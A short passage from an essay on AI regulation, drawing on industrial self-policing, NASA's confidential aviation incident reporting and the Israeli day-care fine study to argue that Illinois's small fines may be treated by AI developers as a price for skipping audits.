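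Older industries provide better evidence. Short and Toffel found that American industrial sites were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Aviation shows that people will report their own mistakes even when safety rules are compulsory. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to do so in confidence to NASA, which is not their regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in well over a million reports.

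A badly designed penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the small fine as the price of extra childcare and stopped feeling guilty. Companies may respond differently from parents, but Illinois's fines are small enough that AI developers might also treat them as a price. A developer that skips its first audit risks a fine of at most $1 million, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more.
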